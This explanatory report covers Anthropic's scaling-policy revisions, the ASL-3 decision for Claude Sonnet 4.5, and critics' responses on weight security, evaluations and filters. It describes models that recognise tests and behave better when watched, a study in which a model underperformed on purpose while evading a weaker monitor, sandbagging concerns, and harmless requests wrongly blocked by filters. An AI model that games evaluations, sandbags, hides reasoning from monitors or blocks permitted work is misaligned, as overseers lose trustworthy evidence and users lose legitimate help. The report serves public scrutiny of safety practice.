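Clearing a model had also become harder in areas other than weapons. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, without waiting for a firm finding that the threshold required one.

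### What replaced the policy

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), introduced Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models together, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
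|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Covers all CBRN weapons and requires ASL-3 | Covers chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage; Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Help for expert teams | Substantial help to a state programme, expected to require ASL-4 | A model that can replace the rare specialists needed for novel weapons; Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses |
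| When a new study is due | Fourfold Effective Compute, or six months | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when a newly released model is significantly more capable |
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic restricts deployment and further training | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |

The second row matters most for the argument over Sonnet 4.5. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected a model that crossed the upper weapons threshold to need a new and stricter standard. In version 3.4, it recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security at that threshold, but does not commit to doing so alone. It plans instead to extend ASL-3-strength protections to the most likely routes to such weapons, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. A mistake about whether a model had crossed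 the upper threshold would therefore change Anthropic's own obligations less than it would have in 2025, though the danger from the model would be the same.

Anthropic still uses AI Safety Levels as names for its existing safeguards, but it no longer defines future levels as lists of required controls, which it came to see as too rigid. It says developers should instead make a strong argument that their safeguards are adequate.

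Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy was competition. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the world could be less safe as a result.

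The ambiguity of the thresholds was another reason. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, reports that Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and attributes this to earlier versions of the policy, which mixed the company's own commitments with recommendations for the industry. This mixing can only be part of the explanation, because with both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 it was clear who had to act and what ASL-3 required, but the tests could not show which side of the threshold the models were on. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

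The problem persisted after the rewrite. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It now counts the threshold as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate. Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic told US financial regulators on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both judgements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The difference affects when Anthropic must get an outside review.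 Under version 3.4, a Risk Report needs one if it covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold and its public version leaves out important information. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

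## How did safety researchers, critics and users respond?

Few people publicly disputed Anthropic's choice of ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.5. Most of the criticism concerned the policy behind the decision, and much of it dates from four months before the release, in May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. Comments on the Sonnet 4.5 release itself focused more on the model's ability to recognise tests and on filters that sometimes blocked harmless conversations.

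### The choice of level

The day after the release, Mowshowitz accepted both the ASL-3 level and the decision to deploy. The tests were mostly the same as in the previous round, and he thought that anyone who objected would be disagreeing with the policy itself.

Mowshowitz thought the deployment seemed "totally fine so long as we don't lose track", but he was concerned that some scores were "starting to creep into range" of the ASL-4 thresholds. He felt Anthropic had not shown enough "respect" for the possibility that a model might reach ASL-4 within months. The complaint was fair, given how firmly Anthropic had worded its conclusion.

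By February 2026 the warning looked well founded. Reviewing Claude Opus 4.6, Mowshowitz again agreed with a release under ASL-3, but judged that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and would not reliably get the right answer for the next major model. Anthropic had reported that its automated ASL-4 biology tests no longer helped rule anything out, because the model scored too well. It also still described its account of the ASL-4 biological threat as preliminary, as it had in September. Mowshowitz now considered that close to a violation of the policy.

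Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In the final results, none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but five had first suggested that it could or probably would. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Mowshowitz objected that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not. Someone who sees a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold has not ruled it out. The objection is strong because Anthropic had used the same reasoning to put Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further, arguing that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development.

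In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that Anthropic could rule out CBRN-3 even for Sonnet 4 and weaker models, given how far models already outperformed virology experts on some of the best available tests. If he was right, Anthropic was late in extending ASL-3 to its Sonnet models.

### The promise to define ASL-4 first

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of dropping a commitment it made in September 2023. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic had promised "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", which meant specifying both the dangerous capabilities and the "warning sign evaluations" for them before training an ASL-3 model. By May 2025 Anthropic had published broad capability thresholds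 for ASL-4, but not the detailed evaluations.

A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to the changelog in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic decided in March 2025 to drop the promise, less than two months before Opus 4. The company explains that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so having to define the next level's evaluations would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

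The explanation is plausible, since a model can become good at AI research without becoming equally good at biology. Anthropic also changed the policy before it released Opus 4, so the release did not break a commitment then in force. One reader of Lovely's article suggested that Anthropic had not technically reached ASL-3, because it had adopted the standard only as a precaution. This defence is weaker, because the promise was meant to ensure that the next set of tests was ready in time, and Anthropic needed those tests as soon as it had to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4.

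Lovely had a stronger case about how Anthropic announced the change. In the March 2025 entry on its page of policy updates, Anthropic mentioned the new commitment to reconsider its thresholds but not the removal of the old one, which readers could find only by opening a marked-up copy of the policy. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could rewrite its commitments at any time, saying the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely questioned how strong a check this was. The trust was supposed to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but six months later the company's website listed only four directors in total.

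The missing evaluations mattered for Sonnet 4.5, since one of Anthropic's two automated biology tests for ASL-4 had no pass mark.

### Employees and the Security Standard

Greenblatt's main objection in May 2025 concerned theft of the model's weights. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed the range of people its ASL-3 security must stop from stealing them. Anthropic had previously exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement, but it extended the exemption to any employee with access to the systems that process the weights.

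Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote. In the changelog, it argued that the CBRN-3 danger involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

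Greenblatt doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights, and on a natural reading the exemption might cover a large share of its technical staff. The standard still covered criminal hackers, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against them without also trying to stop the employees whose accounts they might use. A stolen model could spread widely even if the thief had no interest in weapons.

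The timing also raised suspicion, because Anthropic relaxed the security requirement just before it took effect, which seemed unnecessary if the company already met it. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic might briefly have been out of compliance, but also listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too costly to keep. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

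Greenblatt did not think the immediate stakes were high, and noted that other companies had weaker commitments. He worried more about later models, because ASL-3 security has to suffice until a model reaches ASL-4. By then it might be protecting systems that can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for novices seeking weapons, who are unlikely to have an accomplice inside the company, but it is less convincing for the full range of models that ASL-3 has to cover. Anthropic made the revision four months before it released Sonnet 4.5, so it did not lower the requirement to suit that model.

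### Could cloud providers reach the weights?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably violating the ASL-3 Security Standard. His argument applied to every model under ASL-3, including Sonnet 4.5. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to guard against attackers that include "corporate espionage teams". Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, some of which compete with it. Habryka reasoned that a team at one of these companies, with an executive's support, could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and copy the model weights.

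Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to all cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but said he could not discuss specific partnerships. He later added that the May revision, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope and doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

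These replies left it unclear whether Anthropic thought it was protected against such an attack or thought it had never promised to be. Much depended on the meaning of "insider", which Karnofsky took to include people at partner companies with authorised access, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka reported asking between 5 and 15 people, none of whom read it that way. Habryka estimated that the broader definition would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers had expected.

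Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He then explained that he meant people allowed to access the weights themselves, and was not sure why the policy referred to the systems that process them. Habryka thought this strengthened the original charge, because most data centre managers presumably have no such authorisation, so the exemption would not cover them and Anthropic would still have to keep them out.

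The participants also disagreed about what someone with physical access to the hardware could do. One pointed out that Amazon had built its Nitro servers so that no employee can reach customer data, and that the security company NCC Group had found no gaps in that design. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own proposals for protecting models in data centres included measures that were not yet standard.

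Habryka has the better reading of the text. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate criterion requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard in a partner's environment. But whether the company broke the policy depends on technical protections that outsiders can't inspect. The practical danger also seems small. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year, and did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

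Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording and that the exchange had added to his doubts about putting so much detail in the policy. He later supported the February 2026 rewrite. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version abandoned many previous commitments and that Karnofsky favoured replacing specific promises with aspirational goals.

### A model that recognises tests

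Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 as its "most aligned" model yet, meaning that it behaved more reliably as its developers intended. It was less prone to problems such as deception and flattery. But it often recognised that it was being tested, and then behaved unusually well. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model said it was being tested, or refused to continue for that reason, about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models.

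Critics worried that the improved scores partly reflected the model's ability to spot a test. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to being evaluated in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness explained some of the model's low rates of deception. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said that every alignment score now came with a mental caveat.

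The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar increase in unprompted remarks about testing, to 16.6% from 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute directly asked the model to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors. The model may have become more likely to mention signs of a test without becoming much better at detecting tests. If so, the older models' scores would be doubtful too, because those models may have detected the same signs without mentioning them.

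Anthropic examined the model's internals to measure how awareness of testing affected its behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that internal features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", became more active during the later stages of training. When researchers suppressed such features during test scenarios, some kinds of bad behaviour increased, but even in the worst case Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse overall than Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained part of the improvement but not all of it.

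This is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was at least no worse than earlier models, but it leaves the size of the improvement uncertain. Mowshowitz pointed out that making a model less suspicious is different from observing it when it is confident nobody is testing it. He still thought the model was probably better aligned in practice, partly because Anthropic's staff had used early versions for real work and seen fewer problems.

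The criticism bears only indirectly on the ASL decision. Alignment tests measure how a model chooses to behave, but Anthropic set the level based on what the model could help someone do. A model may behave better because it suspects a test, but that suspicion can't help it design a virus beyond its ability, so high scores on the virology tasks are still good evidence of skill.

Low scores are harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Fortune (2025) raised the general concern that a model might mask its true capabilities in this way. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published in November 2025, Hobbhahn discussed growing signs that recent models, including Sonnet 4.5, recognise when they are being tested. According to the talk's summary, safety tests now provide much weaker evidence about both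 capabilities and alignment.

Mowshowitz asked how anyone would know if Sonnet 4.5 were sandbagging, or holding back, on the hardest cyberattack tests. Sandbagging could have undermined the case against ASL-4, which depended on the model failing difficult tasks, but a hidden ability would only have strengthened the case for ASL-3. Testing a version without harmlessness training helps with open refusals but does not guarantee that a model shows its full ability.

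Sonnet 4.5 showed little sign of deliberately underperforming. It matched or beat Opus 4.1 on most of the biology tests. When Anthropic told it to underperform without alerting a weaker model that was monitoring it, it did so substantially only if it could reason out of the monitor's view. That test did not measure whether the model was inclined to underperform without being told to.

Anthropic later checked a sample of 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests. It found no explicit sandbagging, but warned that a subtle, unspoken form could easily escape such a check. Mowshowitz suggested comparing dangerous skills with closely related harmless ones. If a model improves at ordinary biology but not at the dangerous kind, testers have a reason to investigate.

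### Blocked conversations

For users, the most visible effect of ASL-3 was that a filter could interrupt a harmless conversation. At launch, Anthropic said it had cut these false positives by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by a factor of two since Opus 4 in May. The figures imply that most of the improvement, about fivefold, came before Opus 4. Without the underlying rates, they do not show how often Sonnet 4.5 users were wrongly interrupted. Because Sonnet 4.5 cost the same as Sonnet 4 and Anthropic recommended it for all uses, the filters probably reached many people who had never used the more expensive Opus models. The total number of wrongly blocked conversations could therefore have risen even as the rate fell.

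Some of the triggers had nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warned that encoded text, long and complicated instructions, and biology questions could all set off the classifiers. The encoded text included git commit hashes, the strings of characters that identify versions of code. This was awkward because Anthropic marketed the model as the best in the world at coding. The company advised people to explain why such material was there, rephrase the request or report the mistake, and it offered vetted researchers a way to apply for access.

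Users could also continue a blocked conversation with Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advised developers to have their software send blocked requests to the older model automatically. This made false positives much less disruptive, though users got a weaker answer. The safety of the arrangement also depended on Anthropic's judgement that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, a judgement Greenblatt had questioned in May.

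Individual complaints are hard to interpret. In *The content policy of the upstream provider message*, a user of the search company Kagi described how Sonnet 4.5 began answering a joking question about mosquitoes, then stopped with an error about the provider's content policy. The mention of mosquitoes may have triggered a biology filter, but nobody confirmed the cause.

Similar complaints continued with later models. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a discussion from May 2026, one user reported that Sonnet 4.6 had paused a request to model the spread of hantavirus in the United States and offered to continue with Sonnet 4. Anthropic later accepted far more disruption with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable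 model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

Press coverage of Sonnet 4.5 mostly treated ASL-3 as a product feature. Engadget's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is Anthropic's safest AI model yet* attributed the level to the model's "sophistication", a simplification of Anthropic's actual reason, which was that it could not rule out a danger. CyberScoop covered the false positives and the Sonnet 4 option, but wrote that Anthropic had trained the model "at AI Safety Level 3", as if the level were a training method. The Fortune and Transformer articles focused instead on the model's awareness of tests, and Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quoted the model telling a tester, "I think you're testing me".
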